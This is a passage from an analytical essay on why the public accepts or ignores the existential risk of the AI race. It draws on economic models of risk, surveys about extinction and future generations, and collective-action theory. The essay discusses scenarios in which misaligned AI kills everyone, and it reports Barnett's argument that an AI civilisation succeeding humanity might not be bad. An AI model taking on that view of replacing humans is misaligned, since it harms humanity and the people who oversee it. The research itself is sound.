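| Infinity | 100% | 14.3% |

Promises of ever greater wealth should therefore do little to persuade the second person. Jones finds it unappealing that someone with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. He also points out that a large body of economics assumes stronger risk aversion.

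The 14% ceiling is also too high, because it assumes that incomes would never grow without AI. If consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, people would get richer without AI, and extinction would destroy those gains too. In Jones's fuller model, which also discounts the future, this growth halves the highest extinction risk that people should accept for infinite wealth, from 14% to 7%. If AI raises growth to 10% a year instead of making everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit is 4.9%.

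Jones also asks how long people should go on using an AI that makes them 10% richer each year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the added risk then equals the gain from the added growth. With logarithmic utility, they stop after 40 years, about 55 times as rich, having taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% chance of extinction.

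If the danger is 2% a year, neither group should start. Starting would make sense only if they valued a year of life at less than five times a year's consumption, but Americans already value it at six. Jones says he made up both danger levels for illustration. Two reasonable people could therefore agree about how to weigh money against death and still disagree completely about AI because one guessed 1% and the other 2%.

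The value of a year of life, compared with a year's consumption, also rises as people get richer. Poorer people should therefore be more willing than richer ones to gamble on wealth from AI. Chinese respondents are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans, which fits this prediction, but people in South Korea, a rich country, are among the least worried of those polled.

### Why longer life restores the appetite for risk

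Someone who already has a great deal of money gains little from an extra dollar, but she can still fully enjoy an extra year of life. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

If the woman with a risk aversion of 2 has 40 years left to live, she will accept at most a 14% risk to become 100 times richer. If AI leaves her income unchanged but extends her remaining life to 80 years, she will accept up to 1 − 40/80 = 50%. If it does both, she compares 40 years at a utility of 6 per year with 80 years at 6.99, and her break-even risk is 1 − 240/559, or 57%.

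Jones gets smaller numbers because his model gives less weight to distant years, but the pattern is the same. When AI raises growth to 10% a year and halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

The argument that AI's benefits are worth the risk therefore depends mostly on the promise of a cure for ageing. A cautious person who expects only more money from AI should reject even a 15% risk of extinction. If she expects centuries of healthy life, she might accept a risk several times as high.

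### Why even a gambler should object to the race

Someone who accepts the risk still has reason to want it reduced. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much a selfish person would pay to make it safer. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

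In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove up to half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output on safety each year for the ten years. When Jones varied these assumptions across ten million simulations, the best share averaged 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, mainly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

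These figures give no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general. Self-interest could explain why people don't demand a halt, but not why they don't push harder for precautions.

Racing can also turn a gamble worth taking into a bad one. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft paper, replaces the single decision-maker in Jones's logarithmic example with two competing teams. The losing team consumes 30% less than the winner. The leader would like to stop at the point that is best for everyone, but its rival would then overtake it. So the leader keeps going until everyone is so rich that the rival no longer thinks winning is worth the extra danger.

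In one version, the best stopping point comes after 40 units of AI use, each of which adds 10% growth and 1% risk. The race continues to 139 units, which lowers the chance of survival from about 67% to about 25%. Expected utility is 6 without AI, 6.7 at the best stopping point and 4.9 at the end of the race, so people would have been better off without the technology. The result depends on the leader having a small head start. If the lead were twice as large, the leader could stop at the best point and still win.

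The draft is unfinished and its numbers are illustrative, but it shows how a person could want AI on the right terms and still reject the terms that competition produces.

### Does this explain the public's behaviour?

Bostrom and Jones work out what people with certain goals ought to prefer, but neither sets out to explain why the public is quiet. Bostrom warns in a note that people's stated preferences may differ from their rational interests, because people may disagree about the facts, care about others, misunderstand what is good for them, or give a pollster the answer that sounds respectable.

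The explanation needs evidence that ordinary people expect the prize, and they may not. In the online debate about regulation, another participant replied that most people don't care about a technological heaven and are noticing the harm that algorithms already do through addictive social media and exploitative gig work. The Minnesota truck driver did not mention a cure for ageing, and he feared that successful AI, in the form of self-driving trucks, would take his job.

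Doubt about the benefits of success can greatly lower the break-even risk. The woman with 30 years left would accept a 97% risk if success were sure to give her 1,000 years. If she thinks success has only a 10% chance of giving her those years, and will otherwise leave her life as it is, her break-even risk falls to 76%. It falls to 24% if she thinks the chance is 1%, and to 3% if she thinks it is one in a thousand. She might have good reasons for doubt, such as expecting that ageing will be harder to cure than the companies suggest, or that only the rich will get the treatment.

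A defender of the explanation could say that people don't need much faith in the technology, because even a 1% chance of a very long life would justify a 24% risk. But that assumes people multiply small probabilities by huge rewards, and their reluctance to bet their lives on a coin flip suggests they don't. Someone who sees a 1% chance of living 1,000 years is more likely to ignore it altogether.

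The polls also count against the explanation. Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, which they would not say if they had weighed the danger and found the present race worthwhile. They might still accept the risk if AI came later. In Bostrom's model, a selfish person facing a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should want AI but should want to wait more than nine years for it, so she too would tell a pollster that it was moving too fast.

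The pandemic is another reason to doubt this explanation. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national output in response to Covid-19, which carried a risk of death of about 0.3%. Some of that loss came from government orders, and he does not claim it was the right amount. But people who sacrifice that much to avoid a small risk of death are unlikely to be calmly accepting a much larger one from AI. They may not believe the danger from AI is as real.

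The prize could also weaken people's objections without removing them. Suppose the woman with a risk aversion of 2, who expects AI to make her 100 times richer, puts the risk of extinction at 15%. That is just above her break-even risk, so she opposes the gamble. But her expected utility falls only from 6 to 5.94, which is like losing about five months of a 40-year life. If she expected no benefit from AI, the same risk would be like losing six years. In either case she would tell a pollster that she opposed the gamble, but in the first she has much less reason to give up her weekends to stop it.

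The explanation in its full form probably applies best to people who work in AI or invest in it. They are more likely to expect the cures and the wealth, and some would also share in the profits and glory. They are a small part of the public, but they have far more influence over the speed of the race than a truck driver does.

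## Time horizon: how far ahead people look and whether future generations count

Most of the 1,000 years that a successful AI might give someone are a long way off, so the prize is worth less to people who care little about the distant future. Writers who attribute the public's calm to short time horizons can mean either that people discount their own future, preferring a good year now to a good year at 80, or that they give little weight to people who are not yet born. Someone can have one attitude without the other. For example, a spendthrift may worry a great deal about his great-grandchildren. The two attitudes also affect a person's view of the race in different ways.

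### Impatience about one's own life

The woman with 30 years left was willing to run a 97% risk of death for 1,000 years because she counted every year equally. Suppose that she discounts the future at 3% a year instead. With steady discounting at a rate r, a life of T more years is worth

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

present years, where a present year is worth as much to her as one lived now. Her ordinary 30 years come to 19.8 present years, and the 1,000 years come to only 33.3. Her break-even risk is therefore 1 − 19.8/33.3, or about 41%. The 970 extra years add just 13.5 present years, because she hardly cares about most of them.

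| Yearly discount rate | Value of 30 years | Value of 1,000 years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1% | 25.9 | 100 | 74% |
| 3% | 19.8 | 33.3 | 41% |
| 5% | 15.5 | 20 | 22% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 10 | 5% |

Impatience makes a selfish person less willing to gamble on a long life. If the risk were 50%, the patient woman would readily take the gamble, but the woman who discounts at 3% would refuse it, since half of 33.3 discounted years is less than 19.8. Anyone who thinks the public is both impatient and calmly betting on a cure for ageing therefore needs to explain why impatient people would accept the risk.

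The woman who discounts at 3% would accept more risk if AI made life much better as well as longer. She would accept a risk of up to 70% if every year after a success were twice as good as an ordinary one, and up to 87% if life stayed the same for 30 years and then became ten times as good. If life improved by 3% a year for the whole millennium, the improvement would cancel the discounting, and her break-even risk would be 98%. But extra wealth may not improve life that much. With a relative risk aversion of 2, becoming 100 times richer makes each year only about a sixth better, which raises her break-even risk from 41% to 49%. An impatient person would need to expect something better than money, such as an end to illness or grief, to find the gamble attractive again.

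Impatience also weakens the motive to prevent a distant danger. Suppose that a catastrophe in 20 years would take away the last 10 of the woman's 30 remaining years. A 10% chance of that catastrophe is as bad as losing a year of life if she counts all years equally, less than six months if she discounts at 3%, and about a month if she discounts at 10%. She might reasonably decide not to spend many Saturdays at protests to avoid losing a month.

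But if the catastrophe is only two years away, she would lose 90% of the present value of her future at a 3% discount rate, and 81% even at 10%. Impatience can therefore explain a lack of concern only among people who think the danger is far off.

### Lives that would never begin

Longtermists think the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a small part of the loss from extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, trace the argument to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would be permanent. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least ten million billion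 (10¹⁶) human lives.

With a number that large, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can justify a long delay. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could have saved all of them, a one-year delay would mean 62 million preventable deaths. For someone who counts all 10¹⁶ future lives equally, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one part in 160 million. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive would need a reduction of about three quarters of a percentage point, more than a million times as large.

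People with a person-affecting view reject the first of these sums because they hold that people who never exist lose nothing. Even so, the view does not limit concern to people alive today. One participant in an online argument about AI pointed out that an extinction in ten years would also kill children born in the meantime, and that killing them seems different from preventing their births. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) cites a figure of 132 million births in 2024. At that rate, about 1.3 billion children would be born in those ten years.

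Barnett, who predicted in 2023 that governments would regulate AI, objects to the standard case for delay on different grounds. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, no matter who enjoys it, so they should ask whether the AIs would have good lives. Barnett argues that the standard case leaves out this question and relies on an unstated preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian value. He grants that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, or that badly designed ones would cause immense suffering, but he has seen few people make those arguments in detail.

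Barnett's critics answered that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. They added that people share genes and a culture with their descendants, who are therefore more likely than AIs to care about the same things. Barnett replied that his critics could not be sure an AI civilisation would be less valuable, either. His objection is a problem for strict utilitarians, but most people are not strict utilitarians and would see nothing wrong with wanting their grandchildren, rather than machines, to inherit the world.

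Barnett's view of ordinary people bears more directly on the public's silence. He thinks most care a great deal about themselves and their families and very little about the species. He imagined everyone choosing between two futures. In one, they enjoy 100 years in a utopia, die painlessly and leave the world to conscious aliens. In the other, they suffer two hellish years, die in pain and leave the world to a new set of humans. He suspected that most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but this shows only that they would not endure torment to save the species. In a fairer test, people would have equally good lives in both futures and choose only who came next.

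Barnett thinks the case for delay is often weak if only people now alive matter. He considered a ten-year pause that cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The pause would prevent about 80 million expected deaths from AI, but about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during those years, and he assumed AI-driven medicine could have saved them.

In another online exchange, one participant said that extinction would be much worse than killing eight billion people, and that this matters a lot for what we should do. Someone asked why that mattered, since he already thought extinction was likely enough for the eight billion deaths alone to outweigh any lives that AI medicine might save. He answered that the case would be far less obvious without future people. By a rough estimate, about half of the people now alive will die within 30 years, so a generation that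 cared only about itself might have to hurry. A third participant disagreed. He thought AI was so dangerous that even someone who would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk by more than a percentage point should favour a delay of about ten years and enormous spending on safety. He put the chance of the world doing anything close to that much at about 7%.

His answer holds for most of the risk estimates that experts give. Suppose a five-year delay would halve the risk. If the risk started at 20%, the delay would save about 800 million of the people now alive, while at most 310 million people would die because of it. If the risk started at 2%, the delay would save only 80 million, and a person would need to care about later generations, or about humanity itself, to support it. People don't need longtermism to object to a race if the risk is high, or to ask for quick precautions at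 any level of risk. A lack of longtermism therefore cannot explain why people who believe the higher estimates stay quiet. It may explain why so few of them treat the danger as more important than everything else.

### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert and his co-authors tested Parfit's guess about ordinary people. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of nearly everyone to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers classed people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

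Someone who considers only the number of deaths should choose the first difference, since today it would mean more than six billion deaths, against fewer than two billion for the second. Most participants chose it, and only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one found extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the last, any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

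| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among people who had ranked the outcomes as expected. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, but the group devoted to preventing extinction had only 71. Every change to the question raised the share, although the increase for the sterility version among Americans was too small to rule out chance.

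Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long-term consequences unless reminded. That seems right, but participants may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, half of the British and 61% of the Americans did not give that answer, so many people who think about the lost future apparently still care more about the deaths. Longtermist arguments also usually depend on the claim that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. In a separate American sample of 183, people were close to neutral on that claim, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

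The values of people who work to prevent extinction differ sharply from everyone else's, which might help to explain why there are so few of them. But the researchers recruited this group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and similar channels. Its members had probably met Parfit's argument many times, and joining the movement may have changed their views.

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but not uniquely bad. In the sample of 183, 78% called it bad, and people felt strongly that humanity should prevent it (6 out of 7 on average). People could vigorously oppose the AI race without considering extinction uniquely bad, since killing even 80% of humanity would be the worst event in history.

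### How much priority people give to preventing it

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 185 Americans in 2022 and found that 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues in 2024, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. As with AI in the election polls, people rated the issue highly on its own but much lower against other issues. Extinction's rank also varied more than it would have if people had ranked the issues at random, which suggests that many people put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

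The median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%, so the low average does not come from a belief that extinction is practically impossible. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority, the median respondent said 30% in the United States and 40% in China. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would be 1.6 billion living people, and a typical respondent could still put some other problem first.

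The researchers tried to change this in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and they set the equivalent threshold for extinction at 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the other group did. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. This did not change their priorities either, and they judged extinction to be less likely than untrained people did, at 5% instead of 12%.

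Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not come from beliefs about how bad or likely extinction is. If so, giving the public better estimates of the danger from AI may do little to raise its salience. However, the experiments lasted only minutes and dealt with extinction from any cause. People might respond differently to a named company with a dangerous product than to a list of risks that also includes asteroids and nuclear war.

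### What people say they owe to later generations

In surveys, people express a surprising amount of concern for the distant future. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers that about 110,000 Europeans in 34 countries gave between 2009 and 2011. In every country except Latvia (48%), most people agreed that reforms should benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". The question did not specify what the sacrifices would be or who would make them.

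In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 603 Americans how many future generations people should have in mind when they make collective decisions, with 25 years to a generation. Most participants fell in a group that averaged nine generations, or about 225 years. Around a fifth, who care as much about distant generations as about near ones, averaged 19. These averages are probably too high, because the question began with a statement that almost everyone values protecting the world for future generations, and because a few very large answers pulled the averages up.

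Law, Young and Syropoulos then asked 499 Americans to place each of the next 50 generations inside or outside their circle of moral concern. On average, concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. People also thought governments should consider about 16 generations. Another 499 people guessed what the average American would say, and they guessed too low, at 21 generations for moral concern and 13 for government.

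Law and colleagues think this mistake may discourage people from acting together. In a later summary, Law and Syropoulos (2026) add that Americans rarely voice their concern in conversation, in the media or in politics. People may keep quiet about things they believe nobody else cares about. But these participants believed that their fellow citizens wanted the government to look more than 300 years ahead, so they would have little reason to feel alone if they worried about what AI might do within ten years.

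People can say that those living in the year 2700 matter morally without giving anything up. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked Swedish adults to divide a fixed amount of imaginary resources between people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500, so participants could help one group only by giving less to another. They gave a disproportionate share to people living today, and less to each later generation. The pattern best fitted a model in which people favour the present over every later time and also discount steadily with distance in time.

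Even so, this exercise changed some views. The researchers told the 1,615 survey participants how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years. A randomly chosen half did the exercise before answering questions about climate policy, and their support for costly policies was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than that of people who answered the questions first. Thinking about descendants seems to increase support a little, but most people seldom do it. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, suggest another possible reason for weak action on climate change. People may care about the future but doubt that the policies will work.

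A purely values-based explanation is hardest to reconcile with the fifth of Americans who do not discount distant generations. If the surveys are even roughly right, this group includes about 50 million adults. They say they care about the distant future almost as much as longtermists do, yet they have not formed a movement against the race either. Something besides a lack of concern for future generations must explain their inaction.

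### When people expect advanced AI

People with ordinary values can ignore a danger they think is a century away, but many Americans expect advanced AI soon. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, which campaigns against the race, described both technologies before asking about them, and this may have made them seem closer.

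*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports similar results from an earlier academic survey. Among Americans who did not answer "never", the median expectation in 2023 was AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The public as a whole was more doubtful, since these medians exclude the "never" answers. Many people were probably guessing, because they mean almost the same thing by "AGI" and "human-level AI", yet the median dates were three years apart. The two surveys used different questions, but in both 2023 and 2025 a typical answer put a major breakthrough about two years away. People who have heard such forecasts for several years, while their own lives have changed little, may not change their plans because of the next one.

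AI researchers at the time expected a longer wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2047. Swedes were closer to the researchers than to Americans. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that many thought human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence were more than 20 years off. A Swede who discounts at 3% a year would care a little over half as much about a disaster 20 years away as about one today. At the same rate, an American who expects superhuman AI in five years would care 86% as much about a disaster then as about one today, so discounting the future does little to explain American calm.

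An American could easily expect superhuman AI by 2030 and still think human extinction is centuries away. Schubert and colleagues cite two surveys from the 2000s in which a slight majority thought humanity would never go extinct, and most of the others thought it would survive for at least another 500 years. Those surveys are old, though, and people who are now asked for the probability of extinction this century give a figure of several percent.

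## Altruism and the cost of acting: why people who object may still do nothing

People who expect the danger soon and care about it may still do nothing, because they doubt that they can change the outcome. A critic in an online debate about AI argued that this doubt could keep the race going even among well-informed, rational people. Each person has only a tiny influence over how AI turns out, the critic reasoned, and so does better to spend the remaining years earning money and enjoying it. The critic was replying to an essay which argued that everybody is on the same side, since a superintelligence that shared human values would give everyone a utopia and any other kind would kill everyone, and that the people speeding up the race must therefore be confused. If the critic is right, more understanding would not be enough, and the world also needs more altruism.

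The critic compared the race to air travel. Climate change may kill a hundred million people, and few tourists would sacrifice that many lives for a trip to Bali. Tourists still fly there because one person's flight makes practically no difference to the climate.

The essayist answered that almost nobody would choose to be rich now and dead in five years over being a little less rich now and then immortal. That is surely right, but ordinary people don't face that choice. Someone who goes to a protest gives up a Saturday for certain but changes the odds only a tiny amount. The essayist also suspected that people who say they are being selfish mostly want an excuse not to think about the problem. The critic agreed that people make excuses, but thought they are best at it when the excuse serves their interests.

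*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of this problem. When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, such as cleaner air, those who did nothing enjoy it as much as those who worked for it. Members of a large group therefore have little selfish reason to help, even if the benefit to each of them would far outweigh the effort. Olson expected large groups to act only if someone forced the members to contribute or gave contributors something extra, as a union might offer its members insurance. Small groups manage better, because each member gets a large share of the benefit and may find it worthwhile to provide it alone.

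Like cleaner air, a slower AI race would protect people whether or not they had marched for it. The companies are few, and each could gain or lose billions of dollars from a single law, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists.

### Why it can be rational not to know

Learning about AI also takes effort, and a citizen gains little from it. Anthony Downs made this point about politics in general in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and economists call the result *rational ignorance*. If one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate is worth $10,000 to a voter, then finding out which candidate is better is worth a tenth of a cent to her. That gain alone would not justify spending an evening on it.

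Some theorists conclude that people vote because it feels good and shows whose side they are on, much like cheering at a football match. This is called *expressive voting*. The economist Bryan Caplan extended the idea to beliefs in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Unlike a shopper who picks bad fruit, a voter who is wrong about trade policy loses almost nothing by his mistake, so he can believe whatever he finds most pleasant. Caplan calls this *rational irrationality*.

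In 2026 an online essayist applied these ideas to AI, arguing that most people's opinions about the danger will not change it, so they can choose their opinions for other reasons, even weak ones, such as whether a belief makes them look clever or unhinged to their friends. Someone who owns shares in Google's parent company gets a small benefit from the race, which outweighs the negligible effect of his views on his own safety. The essayist thought the rational response for most people was probably to ignore the issue.

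The theory explains why most Americans can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then do nothing about it, since answering requires no sacrifice. It is less good at explaining calm, because a person gives up as little by believing in the danger as by dismissing it. The theory alone therefore does not predict whether people will worry, even though most Americans do.

### What a little altruism is worth

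Suppose that a successful campaign would cut a woman's risk of dying from AI by ten percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, this is worth $1 million to her. Suppose also that her own effort has a one in 100 million chance of deciding whether the campaign succeeds. If she is entirely selfish, the effort is worth

$1,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 cent.

Now suppose that she gives each of her 330 million compatriots a thousandth of the weight she gives herself. Together they matter to her 330,000 times as much as she does, so success is worth $330 billion to her and the effort is worth

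$330,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = $3,300.

If a day of campaigning costs someone $200 in lost time, it is worth going as long as she gives each fellow citizen more than about 1/16,500 of the weight she gives herself. Nearly everyone who does small favors for strangers probably cares about others at least that much. A selfish person would need at least a one in 5,000 chance of deciding the outcome for the day to be worthwhile.

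| Chance that her effort decides the matter | Value if she is selfish | Value if each compatriot counts a thousandth | Value if everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 | $330,000 | $330 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 cent | $3,300 | $3.3 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | A hundredth of a cent | $33 | $33,000 |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone who believes the AI race is dangerous needs only slight altruism to justify acting, as long as she thinks she has even a remote chance of making a difference. If she thinks she has no chance, no amount of altruism is enough. So if she does nothing, she may be selfish, but she may just as well feel powerless.

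Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used the same reasoning to defend voting. In *“Rationality” does not imply “self-interested”*, Gelman (2009) compares a vote to a lottery ticket with a one in 10 million chance of winning a better life for hundreds of millions of people. The size of the country makes little difference, because in a country ten times as large, a vote is roughly a tenth as likely to decide the election but ten times as many people benefit.

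In *Go Vote!*, Brian (2008) agrees that a rational voter needs some altruism, but objects that the model makes "fairly heroic assumptions" and does not explain why so many Americans should vote. The AI example makes heroic assumptions too. Nobody knows the chance that one person's campaigning will decide anything, so the figure of one in 100 million is only an illustration. The example also assumes that the campaigner knows a slowdown would help. If she thinks it 60% likely to cut everyone's risk by ten points and 40% likely to raise it by the same amount, her effort is worth $660 instead of $3,300, and at even odds it is worth nothing.

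Still, the comparison with voting is a problem for explanations that blame selfishness. Suppose the better candidate is worth $50 to each American. To someone who values a benefit to another person at a thousandth of the same benefit to herself, a vote with a one in 10 million chance of being decisive is worth $1.65. The AI campaign is worth 2,000 times as much to her, yet well over 100 million Americans vote in presidential elections and very few campaign against the race.

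One possible reason is that voting takes an hour or so and many people enjoy it or regard it as a duty, so high turnout is poor evidence of altruism. Another is that voters know officials will count their votes, while nobody can tell protesters what their march achieved. People also may not believe that the stakes are close to $1 million each.

The local campaigns against data centres fit this reasoning better. If a data centre would lower the value of a woman's house by $10,000, and an afternoon of collecting signatures has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote, the afternoon is worth $10 to her even if she is selfish. That is a thousand times as much as her effort against the AI race is worth to her. Ten dollars may still not be enough to make her collect signatures, but it would be if she also cared a little about her neighbours.

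### Whether generous people take part more

Political scientists have tested the link between altruism and participation with the *dictator game*, in which a player receives some money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. In a 2006 study, James Fowler found that people who gave more were more likely to vote in real elections, but mainly if they identified strongly with a political party. Christopher Dawes, Peter Loewen and Fowler reported in 2011 that players who tried to maximize the total payoff took part in politics more than selfish players did, while players who mainly wanted equal payoffs took part no more than selfish players.

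Both findings fit the arithmetic, because a generous person has a reason to vote only if she thinks one side would do more good. But they do not show that making people more generous would make them more active, since generous people may differ from the rest in many other ways.

Party may matter a good deal for AI, because many Americans trust neither party on the issue, and a generous person among them has no obvious side to back. She might vote in every election and still see no way to vote against the AI race.

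### "If I stop, someone else will build it"

People who work for the developers face a similar problem. The 2026 essayist imagined an employee whose work raises the risk of extinction by 0.001%, and thought she might rationally treat this as zero. If she values her own life at $10 million, the added risk to her is equivalent to losing $100, and her salary may be a thousand or ten thousand times that. But a one in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If she gave each of those people a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, the harm would be as bad for her as losing $800 million.

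She can reply that the harm will happen anyway, because her employer would replace her or a rival would do the same work a few months later. This excuses her only if almost all of the harm would happen without her. If she earns an extra $1 million by staying, others would have to offset about 99.9% of the effect of her leaving. If they offset only 99%, she would still be responsible for 800 expected deaths.

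In June 2025, more than a year before he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Elon Musk said publicly that he had been slow to work on AI for fear of making *Terminator* real, until he realised that it was happening with or without him. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, and he preferred to participate. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but he had partly accepted the chance that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

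Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote these remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that such incentives are part of the story but think the explanation is "somewhat overdoing things". Inventors have often destroyed themselves without any rival to blame. For example, Max Valier, an Austrian who built rocket-powered cars and planes in the 1920s, died when an experimental engine exploded.

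Yudkowsky and Soares think that the leaders of AI companies have mostly grown used to enormous risks and fallen in love with hopeful ideas. Engineers generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in 50 years, whereas Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25% and presented this as a 75–90% chance that everything would go fine. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many leaders who talk about extinction have never really felt that it could happen to them and their friends.

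Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence against the "someone else" argument is its timing. AI researchers now often say that China would otherwise get there first, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers did not say this when OpenAI began. If so, it cannot have caused the original decision, though it may still keep people in the race today. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who truly expected disaster whoever won would at least propose a treaty. Their claims about what executives feel are guesses, as they admit, though they spoke to many of these people before the companies existed.

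More altruism would not necessarily stop the developers either. Someone who believes that her company is more careful than its rivals, and that one of them will build superintelligence anyway, has an altruistic reason to help her company win. Her goodwill would then speed up the race, which the critic in the online debate attributed to a lack of goodwill.

### Whether people feel powerless

Survey questions about feeling powerless over AI mostly concern its use in people's own lives, and much less often their influence over companies or governments. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults, 57% said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and about six in ten wanted more control. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults a year later, 53% felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their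 healthcare, and 63% wanted more say, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*.

A patient who cannot stop her hospital from using AI might still think she could help change the law. White adults were also much more likely to report little or no control over AI in their care (60%) than Black adults (43%) or Hispanic adults (40%). If the question measured political powerlessness, it would be surprising for white adults to report it most often.

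According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively. In an earlier Pew survey, from 2025, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats are also more likely to say that AI is moving too fast. Some of their distrust is presumably distrust of Trump, but whatever its source, it means that the people more likely to object have less reason to expect lobbying Washington to work.

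The public has a version of the "someone else" argument too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026 and found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. People who think a race between states is unavoidable may object to the danger and still see no point in demanding a halt. Others reject the premise, including Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah interviewed for the Los Angeles Times report on the AP poll, who could not see why another country's actions should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

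People deciding whether to join a movement may care more about whether it can win than about their own influence. When Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled dozens of studies in 2008, they found that people who believed their group could succeed were more likely to take part in collective action or to intend to. Feeling a sense of injustice and feeling part of the group mattered about as much.

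Many Americans do not expect anyone to stop superhuman AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the pollster Bryson Gillette's full results for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never exist or should wait until developers had shown they could control it. But 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected something to prevent it. At least 31% (64 + 67 − 100) therefore opposed rapid development but expected superhuman AI anyway. Some of them may have expected developers to prove it safe first, so they may not all have given up.

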